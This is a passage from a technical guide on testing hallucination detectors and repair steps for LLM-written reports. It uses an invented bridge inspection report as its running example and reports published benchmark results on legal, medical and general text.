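Another seven reports each contained a real error that clinicians had later documented. Llama and the best trained model each caught four of the errors. Both missed a case in which the radiologist had left out a "no" or "not", a mistake that can reverse a finding. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that results on planted errors may be too optimistic.

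Internal checks also miss any error that is consistent throughout the report. As *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) points out, many hallucinations contradict nothing else in the text. If the bridge report gives road salt as the cause only once, there is no second statement to compare it with. A summary that the model writes from a body already containing "12 mm" will probably repeat the wrong unit.

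For the bridge report, code can collect every figure for pier 2 and list any that differ in value or unit. A verifier can then check each sentence of the summary against the body, including whether "may need repainting" has become "needs repainting". This check should come after the last edit, because correcting the unit in the body could leave "12 mm" in the summary.

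## Measuring how many errors the checks miss

When a check flags nothing in the bridge report, the report may be sound or the check may have missed an error. Measuring how often a check misses errors requires running it on text whose errors are already known. This test gives a miss rate (the share of real errors that the check lets through) and a false-alarm rate (the share of correct claims that it flags). Many papers instead report recall, one minus the miss rate, and precision, which here means the share of flags that point to real errors.

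### Running the test

The procedure has five steps:

1. The tester collects drafts that contain errors. Natural errors are ones that a model made while writing. Planted errors are ones that the tester adds, such as changing "12 per cent" to "12 mm".
2. Two people who know the field label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, without seeing the check's verdicts or each other's labels. A third settles disagreements. With planted errors, they also confirm that each altered claim is wrong and the rest of the draft is right.
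3. The tester runs the check with the same model, prompt and search that the finished pipeline will use.
4. The tester counts misses and false alarms separately for each type of error.
5. Someone repeats the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of source document changes.

Planting errors is quick and gives the tester as many of each type as needed. Natural errors show what the pipeline gets wrong in practice, but they are scarce. If 1.5 per cent of claims are wrong, experts have to label about 3,300 claims to find 50 errors.

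Small tests give imprecise results. Suppose the tester plants 50 errors in copies of the invented bridge report and the check misses 5. The measured miss rate p is 10 per cent, and the Wilson interval gives the range for the true rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The range is about 4 to 21 per cent. With 50 misses in 500 errors, it would narrow to 8 to 13 per cent.

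The check can also miss one type of error far more often than its average miss rate. Suppose the 50 errors are of five types, with ten of each, and four of the five misses are sentences that dropped the inspector's "may". The miss rate for that type is 40 per cent, with an interval from 17 to 69 per cent. Even for a type with no misses in ten, the true rate could be as high as 28 per cent. To show that the check misses fewer than 5 per cent of unit errors, the tester would have to plant at least 73 of them, and the check would have to catch them all.

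### Why most flags can be false

Suppose a set of reports contains 1,000 claims, of which 15 are wrong. A check with a miss rate of 20 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Correct claims | about 49 | about 936 | 985 |
| All claims | about 61 | about 939 | 1,000 |

The check catches most of the errors, but only about one in five of the claims it flags is wrong. The editor has to review 61 claims to correct 12, which is still far less work than checking all 1,000.

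Precision depends heavily on the share of claims that are wrong. If a better writing model made only 5 errors in 1,000 claims, the same check would flag about 54 claims, of which 4 would be wrong. In a balanced test set, where half the claims are wrong, 94 per cent of the claims it flagged would be wrong. A published precision is therefore a poor guide to how the check will perform on a report unless the test had a similar share of errors.

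Overall accuracy can mislead too, since a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 98.5 per cent of these 1,000 claims. Ren (2026) met this problem in *MAM-AI* when choosing a model to judge answers from a medical question-answering app. Ren compared several models' judgements with 6,853 made by physicians on whether answers met certain criteria. Where the physicians agreed with one another, a rule that always answered "met" matched them 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for GPT-5. But the rule identified none of the criteria that physicians had marked as not met, while GPT-5 identified 81.9 per cent of them.

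### Planted errors and natural ones

Much research on detecting hallucinations still relies on *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 17,790 model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. Six models produced the responses by answering everyday questions, summarising news and describing restaurants from supplied text, and 43 per cent of the responses contained at least one hallucination. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, caught 98 per cent of the faulty responses in the test portion, but 53 per cent of its flags were false. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the collection caught 81 per cent, and 23 per cent of its flags were false. It missed 45 per cent of the faulty summaries.

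The six models that wrote the text all date from 2023, but researchers still use it to test new detectors, as in *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026). One reason is that human labels are expensive. *CORTEX* (2026) describes RAGTruth as the only public collection of RAG output with human hallucination labels detailed enough to test detection word by word.

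A detector can also score well on RAGTruth by recognising which model wrote a response or what type of task it was given, rather than by finding errors. In the question-answering part, the share of faulty responses ranges from 4.4 per cent for GPT-4 to 51.2 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), so a detector that only recognised Llama's style would have an advantage. The type of task is a similar clue, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). Annotators found hallucinations in 69 per cent of the restaurant descriptions but only 29 per cent of the answers to questions. On the full collection, a rule that flagged every restaurant description and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.61, close to GPT-4 Turbo's 0.63 on the test portion.

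Planted errors can contain clues that natural errors lack. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared two detectors on both kinds of error. The planted errors came from HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 deliberately wrote wrong answers. The natural errors came from RAGTruth's questions and from TRIVIA+, a new collection of answers by three models. One detector was a small Mistral model trained separately on each collection, and the other was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

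| Collection | Faulty answers | Trained detector: missed | Trained detector: false alarms | Prompted judge: missed | Prompted judge: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (planted) | 50% | 1% | under 1% | 13% | 24% |
| RAGTruth questions (natural) | 18% | 30% | 9% | 14% | 20% |
| TRIVIA+ (natural) | 35% | 23% | 30% | 18% | 29% |

The trained detector was almost perfect on planted errors and much worse on natural ones, probably because it had learned to recognise how a model writes when told to be wrong. The prompted judge, which had no such training, had rates that changed much less. Its F1 still fell from 0.83 on HaluEval's planted errors to 0.62 on RAGTruth's natural ones, mainly because a smaller share of RAGTruth's answers were faulty. The drop in F1 therefore doesn't show that natural errors were much harder for the judge to detect.

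Every detector did worse on long sources. On TRIVIA+, the prompted judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on source texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. A 40-page inspection record is much longer than 5,000 characters. Trained detectors also tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, as *RAGognizer* (2026) found with LettuceDetect, so a team that buys one should test it on its own reports.

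### When the labels are wrong

A miss rate is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it, and RAGTruth's annotators missed many errors. Two independent annotators agreed on 91.8 per cent of responses and 78.8 per cent of the marked passages, but when other researchers relabelled 408 of the responses, the number of hallucinated passages rose from 86 to 865. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,675 responses and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original annotators had.

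Missing labels make a good detector look bad, because when it flags a real error that the annotators overlooked, the flag counts as a false alarm. Some of HalluGuard's many false alarms on RAGTruth may therefore have been real errors. Measured against the corrected labels for the 408 responses, Yu and colleagues' system missed 28 per cent of the faulty responses, and about 15 per cent of its flags were false. Two of the researchers did the larger relabelling themselves, so ideally an independent team would repeat that part of the test.

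Labels written by a model can make a detector look better than it is. Chen and colleagues had a commercial model label the TRIVIA+ test answers, and its labels matched the human ones only 74.9 per cent of the time. A judge prompted with a few examples scored an F1 of 0.93 against the model's labels but 0.69 against the human ones. The labelling model had received almost the same prompt, so it probably made many of the same mistakes as the judge. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces the dependence on one model by using judges from three model families, and measures how often they agree. All three could still make the same error.

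Human labels can also be wrong. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were right about 77 per cent of the time individually and 89 per cent of the time when two of them agreed, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. Labelling a specialist report also requires expert judgement, for example about whether "pier 2 needs attention" is a fair summary of "may need repainting". The tester should record which labels are disputed and calculate the miss rate with and without them.

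### Legal claims: PARCEL

American lawyers often follow a citation with a short bracketed note on what the case shows, such as "holding that" followed by the rule. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, used such notes to build PARCEL, a test of whether a court decision supports a claim. It contains 3,396 claims about 85 decisions of the New York Court of Appeals from 2024 and 2025. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and do not contain the rest.

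A model first wrote claims that each court decision supported. Using the full decision, it then altered them into claims that the decision contradicted or did not contain, so that they would match the judge's vocabulary. Seven models then received the whole decision with one claim at a time and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not found". The test therefore excludes errors caused by retrieving the wrong passage.

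| Model | Accuracy | Contradicted claims accepted | Absent claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.97 | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.94 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 4.4% | 48.8% |

On average, the models accepted 15.4 per cent of the absent claims as supported, compared with 4.3 per cent of the contradicted ones. They wrongly rejected only 2.2 per cent of the supported claims. Llama raises the average for absent claims, but without it the figure would still be 9.9 per cent, more than twice the rate for contradicted claims. A contradicted claim conflicts with a particular sentence that the model can find, whereas to reject an absent claim the model has to conclude that nothing in the whole decision supports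 it.

The results also varied with the way the claim had been altered:

| Alteration | Correct label | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Reversed the outcome | Refuted | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Swapped a name or statute for another in the same decision | Refuted | 0.91 | 0.80 |
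| Credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, or the reverse | Refuted | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Added a plausible detail that the decision does not give | Not found | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Stated that the court declined to address an argument that the decision never discusses | Not found | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Added a precedent that the decision does not cite | Not found | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Invented citations had the lowest average, but much of that is due to Llama, which labelled only 24 per cent of them correctly. The other six models averaged about 83 per cent, almost the same as their 84 per cent on arguments that the decision never discusses. An invented citation may name a real case that the decision doesn't cite, so looking the case up in a catalogue would not expose the error. Ordinary code can expose it by searching the decision for the case's name.

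The top score calls for some caution because Gemini 3 Flash, the best-scoring model, may have written the claims it was judging. It extracted the lawyers' notes that served as examples for the generated claims, and Demir and Canbaz name no other model in describing how they built the test. The labels come from the instructions given to the writing model, and the paper does not describe any lawyers checking them.

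At least one label in PARCEL is debatable. A claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident", but the decision gave only the number of the traffic law that covers this offence. PARCEL labels the claim "not found", and at least six of the seven models gave a different answer. Demir and Canbaz conclude that the models relied on memorised law, which is probably right. But if the source set had included the statute, the claim would have been supported.

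Three quarters of PARCEL's claims are false, so its accuracy figures do not apply directly to a legal memo. If a memo had 1,000 claims and 15 were absent from the sources, a check with the models' average rates would flag about 34 claims, including 13 of those 15, and miss the other two. An actual pipeline would probably do worse, because it also has to find the right decision.

### Mental-health replies judged without sources

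Some of the highest published miss rates come from checking replies from mental-health chatbots, a harder task than checking a claim against a passage. Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on this task in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*. Of 4,418 replies, 87 contained a hallucination. GPT-4o-mini caught 9.3 per cent of them, GPT-5 15.4 per cent and o3, another OpenAI model, 7.6 per cent. On a second, public collection, GPT-4o-mini caught only 1.6 per cent. The judges rated severity from 1 to 10, and the researchers used the cut-off that gave the best F1, so a badly chosen threshold does not explain the low detection rates.

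The judges saw the user's message and the chatbot's reply but no source document, so they had to recognise an invented drug name or statistic from memory. Their miss rates therefore do not show how many errors a claim check would miss when given the right passage. They are a good reason to supply the sources when asking a model whether a draft "contains hallucinations".

The people who labelled replies disagreed as well. Three annotators had to agree on each final label, and a senior expert settled disputes. The annotators included clinicians, administrators, patients and carers. In a separate study, 233 people labelled replies on their own. The researchers dropped everyone with an F1 below 0.2, and the remaining 55 had an average F1 of only 0.54. Licensed mental-health providers averaged 0.43 and members of the general public 0.67. Either the professionals were worse at spotting hallucinations,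 or the final labels reflect something besides clinical accuracy, and confidence intervals don't account for that uncertainty.

Hussain and colleagues also trained a classifier on features that a language model extracted from each reply, such as signs of invented names and doubtful wording. It caught 67 per cent of the hallucinations, and 77 per cent of its flags were correct. But its published scores imply that about half the replies in the test sample were faulty, compared with 2 per cent in the original collection. If its miss and false-alarm rates were the same on the original collection, only 6 or 7 per cent of its flags would be correct.

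### A two-step audit of medical answers

A second model can check which of a detector's flags are real. Ren used this approach to audit answers for a maternal and newborn care app, which is designed for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar and draws its answers from 87 guideline documents. Three models received 2,989 questions with relevant guideline passages and answered them under three prompts. Lynx-70B, a specialised hallucination detector, passed or failed each answer. GPT-5 then sorted the failed answers into contradictions, unsupported additions, omissions and refusals. Only the first two counted as hallucinations.

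For Gemma 4, the small model used in the app, the Lynx detector flagged 169 answers under the original prompt, not counting a few that GPT-5 could not classify. GPT-5 confirmed 79 of these as hallucinations, and the other 90 were incomplete answers or refusals. Ren gives Lynx's precision as 0.36 to 0.57, but the counts for the nine combinations of model and prompt imply a range of about 0.47 to 0.93. The lower figures may come from a different sample. Both ranges show that Lynx raised many false alarms, and that their share depended on which model wrote the text.

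Sorting the flags reduces false alarms but cannot recover errors that the detector, Lynx, missed. To estimate how many there were, Ren had GPT-5 judge 50 of the passed answers for each combination of model and prompt and scaled up the result. For Gemma 4 with the app's final prompt, the estimated share of unfaithful answers rose from 3.3 to 23.1 per cent. For Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, with the most detailed prompt, it rose from 1.0 to 96.0 per cent. If these estimates are right, Lynx caught about one in seven of Gemma 4's unfaithful answers and one in a hundred of Qwen's.

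Ren regards the higher estimates as unreliable because GPT-5 treated sound medical detail as unsupported whenever it was missing from the supplied passages. Long answers contain more such detail, so they failed more often. But a true statement is still unsupported if the sources do not contain it. Some of the detail may have appeared in parts of the guidelines that GPT-5 did not see. Without clinicians' labels for the passed answers, nobody can tell how many errors Lynx missed.

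Sampling passed text is also inefficient when errors are rare. In the earlier example, 3 of the 939 unflagged claims were wrong. A random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 85 per cent of the time, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the check misses nothing. Planted errors give a much more precise miss rate for the same effort, if they resemble real ones.

A test that uses only real errors gives a very imprecise estimate of the miss rate when there are few of them. In Warr and colleagues' study of radiology reports, the best prompted model missed three of seven errors, so the 95 per cent interval for its miss rate runs from 16 to 75 per cent.

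### Finding the exact words that are wrong

A flag is more useful if it shows the editor which words are wrong. On RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo flagged nearly every faulty response but marked only 61 per cent of the hallucinated text. Only 18 per cent of the text it marked was hallucinated, so an editor who trusted the marks would have changed a lot of correct text.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested newer models on this task with a benchmark called HALUCHECK. They planted errors in Wikipedia passages and in answers to factual questions, then asked 14 models whether each text contained an error, which words were wrong and how to correct them. Half the texts were sound. These are some of the results in English:

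| Model | Detection score | F1 for finding the wrong words | Right correction, once found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 73.0 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 60.1 | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 47.0 | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 42.9 | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3 | 42.6 | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63.5 | 25.3 | 40.5% |

The detection score gives half a point for "uncertain", which makes models that often give that answer look weaker than they are. GPT-5 Mini answered "uncertain" 56 per cent of the time, but about 84 per cent of its definite answers were right. GPT-5.4 answered "uncertain" much less often, and about 75 per cent of its definite answers were right. A pipeline could send uncertain cases to an editor, so the tester should report those cases separately.

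As in the mental-health study, the models had to judge these texts without a source. Adding web search results improved the scores of five Qwen models, and a claim check with the right passage should have a similar advantage. HALUCHECK also includes records of AI agents using tools, some with planted errors. In one, a database returned the author number 5 and the agent reported 8. Judging these records is closer to checking a report, because the evidence is in the text. Guessing would score about 50, and no model scored above 72.4 in English or 64.6 in Chinese, so having the evidence somewhere in a long record was evidently not enough to make the judgments reliable.

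HALUCHECK also shows two practical problems with planted errors. Qiu and colleagues graded the errors in factual texts by difficulty, and the models caught 88 per cent of the obvious errors, 77 per cent of the moderate ones and 82 per cent of the subtle ones, so the errors meant to be subtle were easier to catch than the moderate ones. People who inspected a sample judged 98 per cent of the planted changes in English factual texts to be valid, but only 84 per cent of those in Chinese agent records, so some of the errors the models seemed to miss in those records may not have been errors.

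Results on planted errors predict performance on natural errors better for some kinds of text than for others. Across the 14 models, the correlation between accuracy on planted errors and accuracy on natural errors was 0.95 for the English factual texts but only 0.17 for the agent records. Even a correlation of 0.95 shows only that the test ranks the models roughly correctly, since every model could still miss more natural errors than planted ones.

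### Testing several checks together

A pipeline with several checks needs a combined miss rate. A claim check that misses 20 per cent of errors and a repetition check that misses 30 per cent would together miss 6 per cent if their misses were independent, but 20 per cent if the repetition check also missed every error the claim check missed. *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that researchers usually test different families of detectors separately, on different data, so the overlap between their errors has not been measured.

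PARCEL gives some idea of how much models' errors overlap on the same task. All seven models misjudged only eight of its claims, which Demir and Canbaz take as a sign that combining models could help. But if the models' errors were independent, the expected number at their published accuracy rates would be far below one. Some claims were hard for every model, and checking with a second model helps least on those.

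The difficulty of the test also depends on where the tester plants the error. If the tester changes "per cent" to "mm" in a finished bridge draft, fresh runs from the correct passage will give "per cent", and the repetition check will catch the error easily. Removing the table heading from the retrieved passage is a harder test, because every run can then make the same error and the claim check can miss it. This is also much closer to how the error in the invented draft arose.

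A tester could plant some errors in the drafts and others in the passages, and record which checks catch each one. The test drafts should be different from those used to write and adjust the prompts, since a prompt can become too closely fitted to familiar errors. Competing detectors should all run on the same labelled drafts. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does not directly compare its system with LettuceDetect or MiniCheck, because the systems differ in training data, test settings and measures.

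None of the tests described here used text written by the leading models of late 2026, and none covered financial reports, so a bank or an engineering firm will have to measure its own miss rate. It can start with a test set of planted errors, chosen from the types that would do the most harm, and add every real error that editors or clients find later, especially those that all the checks missed.

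## Repairing flagged claims and deciding whether to release the report

A flag marks a claim that may be wrong. A person or a program then has to change the report, and the change can make the report worse, especially if the flag was a false alarm.

### Five responses to a flag

| Response | In the invented bridge report | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | Remove the sentence on section loss at pier 2 | The report loses one of its main findings |
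| Edit only the wrong words | Change "12 mm" to "12 per cent" | "Up from 8 mm" stays in the same sentence, and "12 mm" stays in the summary |
| Retrieve again and rewrite | Search for the corrosion table and write a new sentence | The new sentence drops a detail or adds an error |
| Mark a gap | Replace the remark about road salt with "GAP: cause of the corrosion" | After a false alarm, the gap hides a finding that the sources support |
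| Send it to an expert | Ask the engineer whether pier 2 "requires" repainting | The review takes time, and the engineer may accept the error |

The best response to a flagged claim depends on what the sources contain. If they give the correct figure, changing only the wrong words preserves the most of the original text. If the cited extract doesn't support the claim, the system should search the rest of the source set before marking a gap, because the evidence may be on another page. The system can delete a sentence the report doesn't need, such as a closing remark about bridges in general. It should refer questions of judgement to the engineer.

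Removing a flagged claim's citation but keeping the claim makes the problem worse. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools and found that one from Westlaw sometimes relied on overruled court decisions without citing them. They suspect that the tool writes its text first and then suppresses citations to decisions that are no longer good law. A reader then has no easy way to check the claims that are most likely to be false.

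### Changing only the wrong words

In *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking Model-guided LLMs*, Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood repair draft chest X-ray reports one finding at a time. A program extracts each finding from the draft. A checker trained on X-rays then predicts whether the finding is correct and where in the image it should be. Fixed rules turn the result into an instruction, such as "remove pleural effusion", and a language model edits only the sentence containing that finding. In one case, "Left-sided pleural effusion found and the right atelectasis still remains" became "Right atelectasis still remains". Earlier methods deleted the whole sentence, which would have removed the correct finding too.

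The repairs brought reports from all seven tested systems closer to the radiologists' own. RadGraph scores rose from a range of 0.38 to 0.58 before the repairs to a range of 0.43 to 0.67 after them. The paper reports an average improvement of 17 to 30 per cent across several measures and datasets.

The checker was right about 90 to 94 per cent of the findings in four test collections, but most of those findings were synthetic errors. In a real draft most findings are correct, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. To reduce this risk, the system changes nothing when the checker's two predictions are inconsistent, for example when it judges a finding absent but also gives it a location. The method can't add omitted findings or correct errors in severity or measurements, such as a wrong "12 mm".

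*Integrating Knowledge Retrieval and Large Language Models for Clinical Report Correction* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already divided the task into detecting, locating and correcting errors. This division is useful in any pipeline because it shows which step failed.

### Repairing a whole report: Wyvern

Wyvern, a report-writing system from the Polytechnic University of Turin and Huawei, checks and repairs its whole draft before finishing. Motetti, Guandalino and colleagues (2026), in *Wyvern*, describe four steps:

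1. A model splits each paragraph into claims. Every work cited in the paragraph counts as possible evidence for all of them.
2. A second model compares each claim with summaries of those works. If the summaries don't support it, the model reads the full texts.
3. A third model receives the unsupported claims, the reasons for each verdict and the surrounding section. It rewrites claims that are merely imprecise and removes the others.
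4. A fourth model adjusts the headings to fit the revised text.

The team measured 27 reports before and after this stage:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that their citations support (citation recall) | 60.9% | 73.8% |
| The same, leaving out paragraphs without citations | 84.3% | 94.6% |
| Citations that help to support their claim (citation precision) | 67.2% | 75.5% |

In paragraphs with citations, the share of unsupported claims fell from 15.7 to 5.4 per cent. About a quarter of all claims still lacked support, mostly because they were in paragraphs with no citations. Requiring a citation for every claim during drafting would therefore complement this kind of repair.

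Citation recall rises whether the system corrects an unsupported claim or deletes it, so these figures do not measure how much useful content the reports lost. A model judged whether claims were supported, and it may have made some of the same mistakes as the checker.

### What rewriting can break

Asking a model to revise a whole report can damage parts that were sound. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, gave five research agents feedback on their own reports. When the feedback asked for one missing point, the agents added it 90 to 94 per cent of the time, but 24 to 39 per cent of the points the reports already covered became less complete or disappeared. Feedback about format alone damaged 14 to 28 per cent of those points. The share of cited claims supported by their sources also fell in most cases. More detailed prompts and a separate revising agent did not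 solve the problem. Several of the agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

Even when a pipeline rewrites only the claims that a check has refuted, it can add errors. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against retrieved guidelines, and the pipeline rewrote those it refuted. The researchers ran the pipeline three times with each of four search set-ups and audited all 606 claims that the verifier refuted on its first pass:

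| What the audit found | Flagged claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A real hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| A mistake by the verifier | 235 | 39% |
| A difference from another source | 50 | 8% |
| A difference between guideline versions | 37 | 6% |

Automatically repairing every flagged claim would therefore have meant rewriting hundreds that were not hallucinations. The cycle of checking and rewriting usually ended with no refuted claims, but 76 remained in the final answers. Of these, 27 were correct and 49 were real errors, 17 of which the rewriting had introduced. The pipeline was still worthwhile, since the researchers estimate that it cut hallucinated content roughly tenfold.

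These results suggest that the repairing model should receive only the flagged sentence, its extract and the reason for the flag, rather than the whole report. Code can then insert the new sentence and confirm that nothing else has changed. The claim check should run again on the new sentence and on every other sentence that uses the same figure. If the second check also fails, the claim should go to a person, because further attempts may only produce wording that the verifier accepts without fixing the claim. An editor should also be able to reject a flag and keep the original text.

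### From a claim rate to a whole report

The number of errors left after repair depends partly on how many the draft had at the start. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) reports hallucination rates per claim and per answer for eight systems, each of which pairs keyword or embedding search with one of four language models. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

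The table shows five of the 16 results. The fourth column gives the average share of claims that were hallucinated. The fifth gives the share of answers that would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent, calculated as 1 − (1 − claim rate)^(claims per answer).

| System | Law | Claims per answer | Claims hallucinated | Answers affected: predicted | Answers affected: observed |
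|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | GDPR | 17.9 | 1.5% | 24% | 20.1% |
| Embedding search, GPT-4 | GDPR | 6.9 | 3.0% | 19% | 20.1% |
| Embedding search, Llama 3.1 8B | GDPR | 9.2 | 9.5% | 60% | 48.3% |
| Keyword search, GPT-5 | Civil code | 7.5 | 1.2% | 9% | 8.3% |
| Keyword search, Llama 3.1 8B | Civil code | 6.1 | 17.9% | 70% | 45.8% |

The first two systems gave faulty answers equally often. One got half as large a share of its claims wrong as the other, but its answers were more than twice as long. If we assume that errors occur independently, we can predict the share of faulty answers fairly well for the better systems, but we overestimate it for the Llama systems, whose errors clustered more.

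The 1.5 per cent is an average of the rates for individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. The first system's 149 answers contained 51 hallucinated claims, about 1.9 per cent of all its claims. This second rate may be a better guide for a long report.

The labels also need some caution, because Das and colleagues relied on automatic comparisons and list expert review as future work. They report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, which should never exceed the ordinary rate. But for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 6.1 per cent and the ordinary rate is 1.2 per cent, so the two measures evidently don't count the same things.

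The low rates of hallucinated claims did not carry over to new questions. A legal expert wrote another 142 questions, half on the GDPR and half on the civil code. On these, GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated 7.2 per cent of its claims about the GDPR and 11.8 per cent about the civil code. A third of its civil-code answers contained hallucinations, compared with a twelfth on the first set. The paper emphasises that GPT models again did better than Llama, but for someone choosing a system, it matters more that the best system on the first set was no longer ahead on the second.

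In the earlier study, published in a journal in 2025, Magesh and colleagues had people grade the answers. They wrote or collected 202 legal queries and registered them before testing. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly stated that a source supported a claim.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
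| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | 175 words |

Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error and made them slower to check. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most queries, and its complete answers were not significantly more reliable than those of GPT-4 without a legal database. The tools have changed since 2024, so these rates no longer describe the products on sale. But they show why a tool needs testing even when its supplier promises "hallucination-free" citations, as LexisNexis did at the time.

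### What a second check adds

Suppose a report has 200 claims and each has a 1.5 per cent chance of being wrong, so we expect three errors. If a check catches 80 per cent of errors and every repair works, 0.6 errors remain on average. If errors are independent, the report still has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one.

How much a second check with the same miss rate helps depends on how often it misses the same errors:

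| Checks | Errors expected to remain | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 95% |
| One, catching 80% | 0.6 | 45% |
| Two, with independent misses | 0.12 | 11% |
| Two, with misses correlated at 0.21 | 0.22 | 20% |
| Two, with misses correlated at 0.39 | 0.31 | 27% |
| Two, missing exactly the same errors | 0.6 | 45% |

If each check misses a share m of the errors and the misses have correlation ρ, the share missed by both is m² + ρm(1 − m). The two middle values come from studies of language models as judges. Those studies measured all wrong verdicts, including false alarms, so the rows are only illustrations.

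Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, with all nine wrong at once on 5.1 per cent of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole test.

A standard formula converts these correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

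effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the actual number. Hossain's ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5, and the panel of nine to about 2.2. However many judges a developer adds, the result can't exceed 1/ρ, which is less than five in the first case and less than three in the second.

Choosing better models from different companies may not remove the overlap in their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found the strongest overlap among accurate frontier models, including ones from different providers. A different kind of check, such as a program that compares a claim's units with those in the cited extract, may help more. It could catch an error that every language model overlooks, although it would miss most errors of other kinds.

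Running the same check again can also help if its misses are partly random. In the cardiology study, a single run found 36 to 41 per cent of the real hallucinations, and three runs together found 71 to 80 per cent, close to the 73 to 80 per cent expected if each run's misses were independent. But the audit could count only hallucinations that at least one run had flagged, so the true shares are probably lower.

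False alarms can cancel some of the benefit. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the first check would flag about ten correct claims along with two or three wrong ones. If rewriting spoiled one flagged claim in 20, it would add about 0.6 errors, as many as the check missed.

### What expert reviewers catch

Experts looking for errors still miss some. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, radiologists found about 80 per cent of the errors, other physicians 66 per cent and non-physicians 38 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, found 83 per cent overall but only 53 per cent of the errors that added something to a report, while the best radiologist found 89 per cent of these. Invented findings are additions, so a model with a good average may be weak on the errors that matter most here.

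Reviewers can catch far fewer errors when they approve drafts as part of other work. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. They sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. If an engineer missed 70 per cent of the errors left by the first check, review would reduce the expected number only from 0.6 to 0.42.

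Reviewers can catch obvious inventions more easily. An audit in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invention in 50 drafts, a record of procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced did not. The drafts also had six omissions. Omissions can be harder to notice, according to *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, because the reviewer has to recognise what is missing.

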